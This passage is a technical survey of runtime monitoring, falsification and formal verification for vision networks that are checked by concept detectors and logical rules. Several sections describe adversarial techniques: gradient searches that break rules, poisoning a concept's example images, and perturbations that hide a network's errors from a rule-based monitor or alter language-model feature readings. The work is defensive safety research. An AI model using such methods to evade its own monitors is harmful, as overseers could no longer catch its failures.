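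The F1 scores should also be compared with that of an alarm that sounds on every image. Such an alarm finds all the faulty images, and its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, equals the share of images that are faulty. With 27.7 percent faulty, its F1 is 0.43, so Mask R-CNN's best score of 0.466 is a small improvement. The researchers also chose the thresholds that scored best on the test images, and thresholds chosen beforehand would probably do slightly worse.

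EfficientDet's share of faulty images must have been higher than 27.7 percent. The researchers report that its monitor can find at least 98 percent of faulty images with a precision of at least 0.60, which at a share of 27.7 percent would require a larger area under the curve than they measured. The scores fit a share of nearly 60 percent. At that share, a monitor that flagged every image would already have a precision of nearly 0.60 and an F1 of about 0.74. One likely reason for the higher share is that EfficientDet's images were 640 pixels wide and Mask R-CNN's were 400, so the same missed person more easily fills half a window.

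The monitor was more useful for EfficientDet at a high threshold, where at least 95 percent of its alarms were correct and it found about a tenth of the faulty images. This helps a developer find examples of missed people without labelling thousands of photographs. It does much less to protect pedestrians, because about nine in ten faulty images raise no alarm.

Fuzzy logic helped most when nobody had tuned the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, switching from Boolean to Łukasiewicz logic raised F1 from 0.146 to 0.282 on Mask R-CNN and from 0.421 to 0.557 on EfficientDet. At the best thresholds, the gain was about 0.01 or less. Calibrating the detectors changed the area under the image-level curve by at most 0.007. An engineer with enough labelled images to tune the threshold could therefore use Boolean logic and lose little, except on Mask R-CNN when false alarms are much worse than misses.

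Schwalbe and colleagues also tested the converse rule, that a person should have a body part. They counted a rectangle as false if its score was above 0.5 and annotated people covered less than 20 percent of it. Such rectangles were rare, at 1.60 percent for Mask R-CNN and 0.03 percent for EfficientDet. The monitor ranked them well, with areas under the curve of about 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and between 0.89 and 0.99 for EfficientDet. But the best F1 scores were only 0.25 and 0.12, because when faults are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

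Examination by hand produced findings that developers could act on. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a rectangle when an object or the person's own body split the visible person into separate parts. It also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for example by an object or the edge of the picture. The researchers suggest adding training images of people divided by an obstacle.

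### Rules that hold because their condition is absent

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so the limbs rule holds at every pixel where the detectors find no body part, regardless of the network's output there. These pixels make up most of a photograph.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pixels, of which 300 show a limb. In the table, all values are either true or false, and the detectors respond only where there is a limb.

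| Case | Limb pixels detected | Of these, person reported | Rule true at | Consistency | Score where the condition applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good network | 300 | 300 | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Network that misses half | 300 | 150 | 9,850 | 0.985 | 0.50 |
| Network that misses everyone | 300 | 0 | 9,700 | 0.970 | 0.00 |
| Misses everyone, with weak detectors | 30 | 0 | 9,970 | 0.997 | 0.00 |

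A perfect network and a useless one differ by only 0.03 in consistency score. The network in the last row misses everyone but scores higher than the one that finds half of the people, because its detectors rarely trigger the rule. The measured scores of about 0.99 and 0.98 therefore don't show that either network follows the rule 98 percent of the time when a limb is visible. They do suggest that EfficientDet is less consistent, and it scored lower with every version of the formula. But each network had its own detectors, so some of the difference may come from detectors that respond where there is no limb.

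The remedy is to score only the cases in which the condition applies, as in the last column. With fuzzy values, an engineer can weight each pixel by its body-part value:

$$\frac{\sum_p a_p b_p}{\sum_p a_p}$$

The engineer should first set very small body-part values to zero. Otherwise 9,700 background pixels at 0.01 have a total weight of 97, compared with 270 for 300 limb pixels at 0.9. The engineer should also report how many cases met the condition, since a score of 1.00 from three limbs is weak evidence. Counting people instead of pixels prevents one pedestrian close to the camera from outweighing ten in the distance.

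Schwalbe and colleagues partly applied this remedy in their search for odd cases by leaving out pixels with an alarm value of 0.001 or less. This excludes the sky, but also limbs on people whom the network detects with near certainty. The resulting average can be used to rank suspicious images, but it does not measure how often the network complies with the rule.

Scoring only the cases where a rule applies shows how few of them there are. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (2026) points out that an implication is broken only when its condition is true and its consequence is false, and that for many rules ordinary data contain very few examples of this. A test of the limbs rule therefore needs examples of partly hidden people collected on purpose, such as a face above a parked car or legs below an open van door.

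An implication holds whenever its condition is false, and this can distort training. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a network to raise its consistency score, but *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) found that systems trained on rules tend to satisfy an implication by making its condition false. A pedestrian detector could raise its score by weakening its response to limbs instead of reporting more people. After such training, an engineer should check on labelled images that the concept detectors still find as many limbs as before.

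### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm from the limbs rule means that the detectors and the network's output disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Someone who looks at the image can usually tell:

| What the image shows at the alarm | What was wrong | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A person whom the network did not report | The network | Train on more such images |
| No body part, for example a branch | The detector | Retrain it with such images as negatives |
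| A body part but no missed person, for example a mannequin's arm | The rule | Add an exception or another concept |

Whether an error lies in the detector or the rule depends on the labelling instructions. If they define "leg" as a human leg, a detector that responds to a dog's leg is wrong. If they define it as any leg, the detector is right and the rule needs an exception for animals.

Many of a monitor's alarms can come from how its own concepts are defined, as a monitor for driving software shows. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studied driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path, and checked whether the path matched the reasoning. In one case, the model wrote that it would nudge left, and its path did move left within the lane, but because the road curved right, the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Many false alarms came from confusing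 direction relative to the lane with direction relative to the initial heading. When the researchers described paths relative to the lane, the F1 score rose from 0.61 to 0.82 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge.

No one labels the images during operation, but a second model can help narrow down the cause of an error. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the vision-language model CLIP to examine a ten-class image classifier. They divided the classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into activations, and a head, the final layer that chooses the class. They used a linear map to pass the activations to CLIP, which then classified the object from them. If CLIP was wrong when using the activations but right when using the image itself, the encoder had probably lost the information. If CLIP was right both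 times, the activations contained the information and the head had misused it.

The classifier got 163 of 5,000 test images wrong, and CLIP recognised 145 of these correctly. The method attributed 61 of the 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. To check the method, the researchers scrambled a few of the classifier's weights. When they scrambled weights throughout the encoder, it attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they scrambled weights in the head, it attributed 4,571 to the head and 101 to the encoder. But when they scrambled only one block of layers inside the encoder, it wrongly attributed 72 percent of the errors to the head. The method can therefore suggest where to look first, but it can't establish the cause of an individual alarm.

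### Errors that the network and the monitor share

The limbs rule can only catch errors in the network's head, where information about a limb reaches the detectors' layer but the network fails to act on it. Suppose a pedestrian in good light gives a body-part value of 0.9 and a person value of 0.3, for an alarm value of 0.63. If glare weakens the shared activations so that these values drop to 0.1 and 0.05, the alarm value falls to 0.095, even though the network is now less likely to report the person.

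Encoder errors made up 42 percent of the errors that Hu and colleagues could attribute in the classifier they examined. The proportion will differ for pedestrian detection, but it suggests shared errors can be common. Their runtime monitor read concepts from the classifier's activations and compared the pattern with typical patterns for correct and incorrect answers. It flagged 16.3 percent of the misclassified images and 4.9 percent of the correct ones. Since the classifier was right on 96.7 percent of images, about nine in ten alarms would be false. The researchers attribute the weak result to the small number of misclassified images from which they built the patterns. Shared errors probably contribute as well, because if the activations for a ship resemble those for a frog, the concepts read from them will support the answer "frog".

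If the monitor raises an alarm for few of the people the network misses in glare, fog or darkness, the car needs another monitor that uses a different source of information in those conditions.

### Monitors with other sources of information

According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), monitoring methods come from separate research communities, and each covers only part of the risk. The simplest methods treat low-confidence outputs as unreliable. But as *TRIM* (2026) notes, a missed object may leave no output, and therefore no confidence score to check. Comparing several sensors avoids this problem but requires extra hardware.

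A monitor can also compare the network's outputs over time. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) required that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of the frames during its time in that area. They tested the object detector YOLOv4 in the driving simulator CARLA, with 100 ordinary runs and 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs and caught 29 of 31 failures in the difficult ones. In one of the failures it caught, the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in low sun, and the monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it was tracking had vanished without leaving the area. The limbs rule might have missed this failure if the glare had also hidden the limbs from its detectors.

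In both failures that the monitor missed, the network had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The requirement applies only to objects that the network classifies as pedestrians, so it again held because its condition was not met. The same would happen with a pedestrian the network never detected. Yang and Wang propose an extra requirement that a true pedestrian must not be labelled a statue. Engineers can test this on labelled data, but not on the road, where the true label is unavailable. The detection rate of 93.5 percent also overstates the monitor's performance, because Yang and Wang identified failures with essentially the same requirement that the monitor evaluates.

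Another option is to read the concepts from a separate model. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define a concept such as "object grasped" by reference images. A pretrained encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the concept counts as present if this list is close enough to that of a reference image. Rules can then combine concepts over time, for example that a robot must grasp an object before placing it. In a simulated driving task, a threshold chosen to avoid misses raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. On recordings of real robots, the monitor identified the order of the steps correctly in four out of five cases, and in the fifth the encoder barely distinguished between the steps. A separate encoder can therefore fail too, although it may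 fail on different images from the network it checks.

In robot tasks, a monitor can also treat a missing concept as a warning. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, monitored networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They decomposed the activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once, and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active. They then trained a simple alarm on successful and failed attempts. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is inactive, the monitor reports that the robot is about to close its gripper too early. On one network, the alarm had an area under the ROC curve of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for an alarm using the raw activations,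 and raised half as many false alarms.

This works because a successful attempt follows a known sequence, so the monitor can check that the gripper approaches the bowl. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) relies on the same regularity. It uses linear detectors to estimate how far a task has progressed and raises an alarm when progress departs from what is expected. Street scenes follow no such sequence, and the absence of a leg is normal in most images, so it can't serve as a warning that the network has missed someone.

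### Monitoring by operating conditions

A monitor can also check only whether conditions are ones in which the network usually works, without using the network's activations. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, notes that such monitors are easier to engineer because they are independent of the network, but that this independence also makes it harder to predict which inputs that particular network will fail on.

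Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor of this kind for the object detector YOLOv5x6. They used 6,127 driving images from BDD100K for training and 2,626 for validation. The images came labelled with weather, road type and time of day, and the researchers added measures such as brightness, contrast and blur. A learning algorithm sorted the images into ten groups with similar conditions and produced a fuzzy rule for each group to predict whether the detector would miss an object.

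Eight groups came out as reliable and two as unreliable. One unreliable group consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The other consisted of daytime images of city streets under overcast skies, with particular brightness and contrast values. An engineer can read these descriptions and exclude the conditions from the car's operational design domain, as the researchers did. They then tested the monitor on the remaining 87 percent of validation images and compared it with one that raised alarms at random. All figures are shares of the tested images.

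| Outcome | Condition monitor | Random monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object, alarm raised | 1.8% | 20.2% |
| Missed object, no alarm | 39.7% | 19.4% |
| No missed object, false alarm | 1.4% | 23.6% |

The condition monitor rarely interrupted the system needlessly, but it caught only about 4 percent of the images with a missed object. It caught none of the misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead, though this estimate is rough because only about 11 images, or 0.5 percent, contained such a miss. The random monitor caught some of these misses but raised false alarms on 43 percent of the images.

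Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety without reducing availability, and attribute the small gain to having already excluded the unreliable conditions. Yet the detector still missed an object in about 40 percent of the remaining images, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The readable groups are more useful for deciding where a car may operate than for judging individual images, because two photographs of the same street in the same weather can differ in whether a pedestrian is half hidden.

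Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from hazards. For a self-parking car, they trace a failure to detect a pedestrian back to causes such as fog or poor lighting. They connect these causes in a Bayesian network, which models how the probability of one event depends on others, and use it to update confidence in the object detector as sensors measure the conditions. Experts supply the initial probabilities, so the result depends on their judgement until operating data can correct it.

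How the car should respond to an alarm depends on how often the alarms are correct. Yang and Wang list making an emergency stop, switching to a backup system, and slowing down while leaving a larger following distance. If two in five alarms are false, as with the most sensitive setting for EfficientDet, emergency braking would endanger the traffic behind. A false alarm does much less harm if the car only slows down or saves the image for engineers to examine.

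## Searching for inputs that break a rule

A monitor can only react to violations that occur, and a test set may contain few images that a rule applies to. Engineers can also search for violations, which computer scientists call falsification. They start from an image that the network handles correctly and have a program look for a similar image that breaks the rule.

The technique comes from adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to make a network's output wrong. In a position paper in October 2025, Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed altering inputs to break a rule about concepts and outputs, rather than just make the output wrong. A year later, Dankworth and colleagues published a fuller version with experiments.

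### How the search works

Once the engineer has attached the concept detectors and written the rule in fuzzy logic, any image $x$ has a truth value $\varphi(x)$ between 0 and 1. A program can calculate the gradient of this value, which shows for every pixel whether raising it would raise or lower the truth value. The program repeatedly changes all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers it:

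$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t - \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla\varphi(x_t))\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and "clip" keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, applied to the rule's truth value instead of the network's output.

Take the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" and a photograph of a stop sign with confidences of 0.95 for "red", 0.90 for "octagonal" and 0.98 for "stop sign". The researchers used Gödel logic for images, in which "not $a$, or $b$" gives

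$$\max(1 - \min(0.95, 0.90),\ 0.98) = 0.98.$$

To bring the rule's truth value below 0.5, the search has to lower "stop sign" below 0.5 while keeping "red" and "octagonal" above 0.5. In Gödel logic, a single confidence determines the truth value at any moment, so the search works on one confidence at a time, starting with "stop sign". The same pixel changes may also lower "octagonal". If "stop sign" has fallen to 0.40 and "octagonal" to 0.35, the truth value is 0.65, and the search has to raise "octagonal" again. It would succeed with, for example, 0.90 for "red", 0.80 for "octagonal" and 0.10 for "stop sign", which give a truth value of 0.20.

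For the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign", the truth value is the larger of "octagonal" and one minus "stop sign", so it starts at 0.90. The search begins by lowering "octagonal" and can leave the output unchanged. When "octagonal" is 0.10 and "stop sign" is 0.97, the truth value is 0.10. The network still classifies the image as a stop sign, but the detector no longer finds an octagon. An ordinary attack on the stop sign classification would never return this image, because it searches for a changed output.

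### Ordinary attacks as a special case

An ordinary attack on a stop sign succeeds on any nearby image for which the network does not report a stop sign. An image that breaks "red and octagonal implies stop sign" must do the same, and the detectors must also report red and octagonal. With $\alpha$ for the rule's condition and $l$ for the output,

$$\{x' : \alpha(x') \land \neg l(x')\} \subseteq \{x' : \neg l(x')\}.$$

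Every image that breaks the rule is therefore also a success for the ordinary attack. If the engineer replaces the condition with "true", the two sets are equal, so the ordinary attack is a special case of searching for images that break a rule. The same is true of attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer. Making the network report "stop sign" for some other sign breaks the rule "not stop sign", and adding the condition "not octagonal" can't add any successful images.

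This reduces the number of solutions, which by itself makes one harder to find. Dankworth and colleagues describe it as a smaller search space, but the program still searches all the images within the limit $\epsilon$. The theorem is also of little use for the octagon rule on a real stop sign, because it compares the rule attack with an attack that aims for the output "stop sign", and that attack succeeds without changing any pixels.

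Dankworth and Schwalbe sketched another method that might be faster. The activations that a detector classifies as positive fill a half-space of the layer's activation space, so a program could work backwards through the layers and discard everything outside the half-spaces required for a violation. The 2026 experiments used gradients instead, so it is not yet known whether this method would save time.

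### Experiments with digits and traffic signs

The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They used four convolutional networks (LeNet-5, M3, ResNet-8 and VGG-16) and a vision transformer. Their rules covered all ten digits but only eight of the 43 types of traffic sign.

The traffic-sign detectors were trained on 7,227 artificial pictures, each combining a shape, a colour and a symbol. The pictures included a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign, so a detector could not learn "octagonal" by recognising stop signs. The shape and colour detectors were nearly perfect on such pictures. The symbol detectors had average F1 scores between 0.22 on the transformer and 0.65 on VGG-16. Six of the eight traffic-sign rules include a symbol.

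Each colour value in a pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose this limit on the digits and kept it for the signs, where it allows large changes. For example, a pixel with values of 0.8 for red and 0.2 for green and blue can become 0.5 in all three, which is grey. If an altered sign has lost its colour, the network should no longer register "red", so someone has to look at each altered image before counting it as a failure.

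Next, the researchers retrained each network on equal numbers of clean and altered images. They compared standard adversarial training, which uses PGD images that change the output, with training on images that break rules. As a control, they trained on images altered to make the rules hold better.

They also built a version of the traffic-sign data with a shortcut, a small rectangle at the left edge of the image whose colour indicated the type of sign. The table shows F1 scores for traffic signs. The first three score columns are for images altered by the standard attack, and the last three are for networks trained with the shortcut and tested on original images.

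| Network | Attacked: no retraining | Attacked: standard | Attacked: rule-based | Shortcut: no retraining | Shortcut: standard | Shortcut: rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| Transformer | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
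| VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Rule-based training made the networks much more robust to an attack they had not trained on, but standard training did clearly better on three of the five. On M3, even training on the control images gave more protection (0.849) than training on the rule-breaking ones (0.788), so the benefit there did not come from breaking rules. The researchers also seem to have created the attacked images against the original networks and reused them. An attacker who searched again against the retrained network would probably succeed more often.

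Standard training achieved almost all of the improvement, though the researchers consider rule-based training better at removing the shortcut. On the transformer, the additional gain of 0.013 is larger than the standard deviation between runs (0.007 to 0.008), and the control images did not produce it. The gains on ResNet-8 and VGG-16 are within the variation between runs. No network received extra training on clean images alone, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the altered images.

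Rule-based training usually matched standard training on unaltered signs and digits. The exception was VGG-16 on digits, where some runs failed and the average F1 score was 0.913, compared with 0.986 for standard training. Two other standard attack methods gave broadly similar results on the digits.

Retraining also damaged the detectors. Dankworth and Schwalbe had warned of this in 2025 and suggested freezing the early layers or retraining the detectors along with the network. The 2026 experiments left the detectors unchanged, and on VGG-16 the average F1 score of the symbol detectors fell from 0.653 to 0.015 after rule-based training and to 0.009 after standard training. Yet the share of rules that held on the original signs rose from 0.910 to about 0.956 in both cases. The researchers did not use this share as their main measure because a rule always holds if its condition never applies.

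### An experiment with program code

The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model to classify functions in the C programming language as vulnerable or safe. They trained detectors for the five concepts in their rule, under which a function is vulnerable if it has an unsafe memory operation and at least one of the following: a risky size calculation, no bounds check, an unchecked return value or an unchecked memory allocation. A bounds check is a test that keeps a program within the memory reserved for it.

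Because code has no pixels to adjust, the program applied random sequences of edits that preserve what a function does, such as renaming it or inserting code that never runs. On average, 27,032 edited versions changed the model's answer, about ten times as many as the 2,536 that changed whether the rule held.

Further fine-tuning on the answer-changing versions lowered the model's F1 score from 0.569 to 0.423. Fine-tuning on an equal number of rule-changing versions raised it to 0.587, but the increase is less than half the standard deviation between runs. These scores are for unaltered functions, so they show that the rule-based training did no harm, but not whether it made the model harder to fool.

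### Fooling the detector or the network

Suppose the search returns an image that the network still calls a stop sign, although the detector no longer finds an octagon. If the sign still looks octagonal to a person, the network's output is correct and the reading of "octagonal" is wrong. The network may have lost track of the shape and now rely on colour and lettering, which would be a real weakness. Or the search may have moved the activations just across the detector's decision boundary, in a direction that the later layers hardly use.

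Such a move can be small. In the earlier two-channel detector example, the activations 1.5 and 0.5 lie $1.5/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.67, from the dividing surface. Moving them any farther than that straight towards the surface reverses the detector's answer, however the change affects the rest of the network.

Dankworth and Schwalbe think concepts are probably easier to attack than logic, because detectors are imperfect. They suggest attacking the output, the concepts and the rule separately and comparing the images each attack finds. The 2026 experiments attacked only outputs and rules, so they do not establish how often the search merely fooled a detector.

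Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into many features meant to match human concepts. They found that tiny changes to the input text could alter which features were active without notably affecting the model's own activations. They conclude that readings of these features may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing.

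Something similar can happen even when the network predicts the class from its concepts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), attacks on concept bottleneck models can remove a concept, introduce one or do both without changing the predicted class. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) demonstrated these attacks on digits, birds and medical images.

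But altered images can also change what happens inside the network. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, applied four ordinary attacks to five image classifiers and found that the activations differed more from the originals with every layer. In the last layers of two networks, the cosine similarity between original and attacked activations fell to almost 0.2 under the stronger attacks. The study also used an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the original activations, including one that matched windscreens. After an attack, some patterns responded to different parts of the image or became more or less important, and strong attacks replaced some of them with patterns that nobody could interpret. A detector's output may therefore change on an attacked image because the network's activations have changed.

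An attacker can also tamper with a detector before anyone uses it. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) slightly altered the example images that define a concept and left the network unchanged. In one layer, the measured importance of "striped" for recognising zebras fell from 0.90 to 0.39, while random noise lowered it to 0.62. The altered images often worked on other layers and other networks too, so the attacker does not need access to the network under assessment. *GCAV* (2025) reports that combining concept vectors from several layers weakened this attack, but in its case study the attack targeted only one layer. Developers should protect a detector's example images as carefully as the network's training data.

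An engineer can check a violation by running detectors trained on other images or attached to other layers. If they still find the octagon, the search probably fooled only the first detector. If they miss it too, that is weaker evidence that the first detector was right, since one alteration can fool several detectors. The engineer can also move the altered activations back along the first detector's weight vector until that detector finds the octagon again. If the network's output hardly changes, the network was probably not using what the detector measures.

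Another option is to change the concept visibly. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator that can switch an attribute of a bird on or off before drawing it. A person can then check whether the picture shows the intended change. When they tested a concept bottleneck model, the number of changed concepts did not fully explain when the predicted species changed, which suggests that counting them is not enough. They switched concepts at random, so an engineer would still need to search for the combination most likely to break a rule.

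### What a found violation and a failed search show

A single violation disproves the claim that the rule holds throughout the region searched. The claim covers the network and its detectors together, so further checks are needed to find out which is at fault. If the detectors are part of a runtime monitor, the violation matters whichever is at fault, because an attacker could use images like the one found to trigger false alarms.

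An attacker who wants to hide a network's mistake would search for images on which the rules hold. The control attack in the 2026 experiments did this. The original networks misclassified between 87 and 100 percent of the traffic signs the attack altered, yet 98 to 100 percent of the rule checks on those images passed. Most types of sign have no rule, so a wrong classification often doesn't break any. A monitor using these rules would have missed nearly all of the errors.

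A violation may still exist even if a search finds none. On the original traffic-sign networks, the rule-breaking attack reduced the share of rules that held from 0.94 to 0.21 on LeNet-5, but only from 0.94 to 0.85 on M3. M3 may follow the rules more reliably, or the search may have got stuck. The search uses a gradient, which only describes the effect of very small changes to the current image. If a confidence is so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds it, the gradient can be zero and the search stops, even if a violation is nearby.

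A program cannot try every image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 values, and even if each value could only move to its upper or lower limit, there would be $2^{12{,}288}$ possible images. A different starting point, step size or fuzzy logic might reveal a violation that the first search missed, and only a proof covering the whole region can rule out violations.

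## Proving that a rule holds

The standard way to prove a rule is to describe a violation and show that none can occur. For a region $B$ and a rule with condition $C$ and requirement $R$, the statement to prove is

$$\text{there is no } x \in B \text{ such that } C(x) \text{ is true and } R(x) \text{ is false.}$$

A verifier is a program that takes the region, the rule and the network's parameters and tries to determine whether the rule holds everywhere in the region. It finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

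*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers can solve the problem exactly if the network and both parts of the rule are piecewise linear, or made of flat pieces. Many networks are piecewise linear because they use ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative values with 0. Each unit has two cases, so a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations. To avoid checking every combination, verifiers calculate bounds that are certain to contain the true values. If the bounds rule out a violation, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier can split the problem into smaller parts and try again.

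### A worked proof

Suppose the last layer of a network receives two activations, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and outputs "truck" when $w_1 \ge w_2$. Detectors for "wheels" and "ears" read the same two activations, and the difference between their scores is

$$\text{wheels} - \text{ears} = 0.8\,w_1 - w_2.$$

The rule requires the network to register wheels more strongly than ears whenever it outputs "truck", because trucks have wheels and ears would suggest an animal.

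Take the square in which both activations lie between 0 and 1. The network outputs "truck" in half of it, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The verifier needs the lowest value of $0.8w_1 - w_2$ in that triangle. A linear function on a triangle always has its lowest value at a corner, so three calculations are enough:

- At (0, 0), the difference is 0.
- At (1, 0), it is 0.8.
- At (1, 1), it is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

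The rule therefore fails on the square, and the worst violation is at (1, 1). Violations fill a fifth of the triangle, so a tester who tried ten random points there would have an 11 percent chance of finding none.

Now take a smaller region, with $w_1$ between 0.7 and 1 and $w_2$ between 0 and 0.5. The network outputs "truck" everywhere in it. The difference is lowest where $w_1$ is smallest and $w_2$ largest:

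$$0.8 \times 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.06.$$

The lowest value in the region is 0.06, which is above zero, so the rule holds at every point in the region. If the limits allowed $w_2$ to rise to 0.6, the lowest value would be −0.04 and the proof would fail.

Linear programming finds the lowest value of a linear function under linear limits, and standard solvers can do this for hundreds of activations in seconds. But the calculation doesn't show that photographs of trucks produce activations inside the smaller region.

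### Leaving out the early layers

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of proof to a driving network developed by Audi. The network, which serves as a backup for the main system, uses a camera image to calculate the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. One rule was that the network must never suggest steering far left when the road bends right.

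The researchers trained a "characterizer", their term for a concept detector, to recognise from the activations of a layer near the output whether the road bends right. This allowed them to leave all the earlier layers out of the proof. Write $a$ for a list of activations at the chosen layer, $h(a)$ for the characterizer's answer and $g(a)$ for the output that the remaining layers calculate from $a$. Their lemma is that if

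$$\text{there is no } a \text{ with } h(a) = 1 \text{ and } g(a) \text{ forbidden},$$

then no image on which the characterizer responds can lead to a forbidden output. Every image produces some list of activations at that layer, and both the characterizer's answer and the output depend only on that list. The difficulty of the proof therefore depends on the last few layers, not on the number of pixels or the size of the whole network.

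A list of activations that breaks the rule may not correspond to any image. If the verifier can use any numbers, it will usually find one that breaks the rule. Limits on the activations that are guaranteed for every possible image can be too wide to help, since most possible images are noise. Cheng and colleagues instead ran the training images through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof covered only that range.

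Such a proof holds only if the activations stay within the recorded limits while the car is driving. The car therefore needs a runtime monitor that raises a warning when they don't. This monitor is simple because it only has to compare each activation with two numbers.

Separate limits for each neuron still allow combinations that never occur together, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the truck example, the rule fails on the full square at (1, 1). Suppose $w_1$ exceeded $w_2$ by at least 0.3 in all the training images on which the network outputs "truck". With this extra limit, the worst remaining point is (1, 0.7), where the difference between wheels and ears is 0.1, so the rule holds.

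The images came from a section of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. Within the recorded limits, the researchers proved that the network cannot suggest steering far left when the characterizer detects a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in such a bend, and they suspect that a limitation of the network is the reason. The unproved rule matters at least as much for safety, because a car that goes straight in a bend also leaves its lane.

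Some rules failed at an earlier stage because the characterizer detected the concept, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that layers near the output tend to discard information that the output doesn't need. An engineer can use an earlier layer, which is more likely to contain the concept, but the proof is then harder because more of the network has to be verified.

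### Relevant images that the proof omits

The proof assumes that the characterizer is right about every image. To see what happens when it isn't, Cheng and colleagues divide all images into four groups and write a letter for each group's share of the total:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer responds | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
| Characterizer does not respond | $\gamma$ | $1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ |

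The proof covers the images in the top row. The group $\beta$ makes the proof harder than necessary, because the verifier must also rule out far-left steering on some roads that don't bend right, but this does no harm. The problem is $\gamma$, the images of right-hand bends that the characterizer misses. The rule's formal condition is false for these images, so the proof doesn't limit what the network does on them.

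Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds with probability $1-\gamma$. This figure can look much better than the protection it describes, because $\gamma$ is a share of all images, including those to which the rule doesn't apply. Right-hand bends make up a share $\alpha + \gamma$ of all images, so the share of bends that the proof omits is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer detects 90 of them. Then $\alpha$ is 0.09, $\gamma$ is 0.01 and $1-\gamma$ is 99 percent, but the proof omits one bend in ten. If 10 of the 1,000 images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses all of them, $1-\gamma$ is still 99 percent, although the proof covers no bends.

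The share of bends that the proof omits is the characterizer's miss rate, which an engineer can estimate from labelled images. Even if the characterizer detects all of 300 test bends, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1 percent. Lowering its threshold reduces misses but enlarges the set of activations that the proof has to cover, so the proof may fail. The engineer can directly check the network's output for bends in the training data that the characterizer misses, and Cheng and colleagues assume in their guarantee that these outputs are safe.

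A detector error weakens a proof if it can make the rule hold when it should fail. This error is a miss when the concept is part of the rule's condition, like "road bends right", and a false detection when the concept is part of the requirement, like "wheels" in the truck rule.

### Separate networks as concept detectors

A characterizer can detect a concept only if the layer it reads has kept the relevant information. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this limit by detecting concepts with separate "specification networks" that take the image as input. In their example, if a specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network must output "decelerate". They advise training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks don't make the same systematic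 errors. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply such networks as references.

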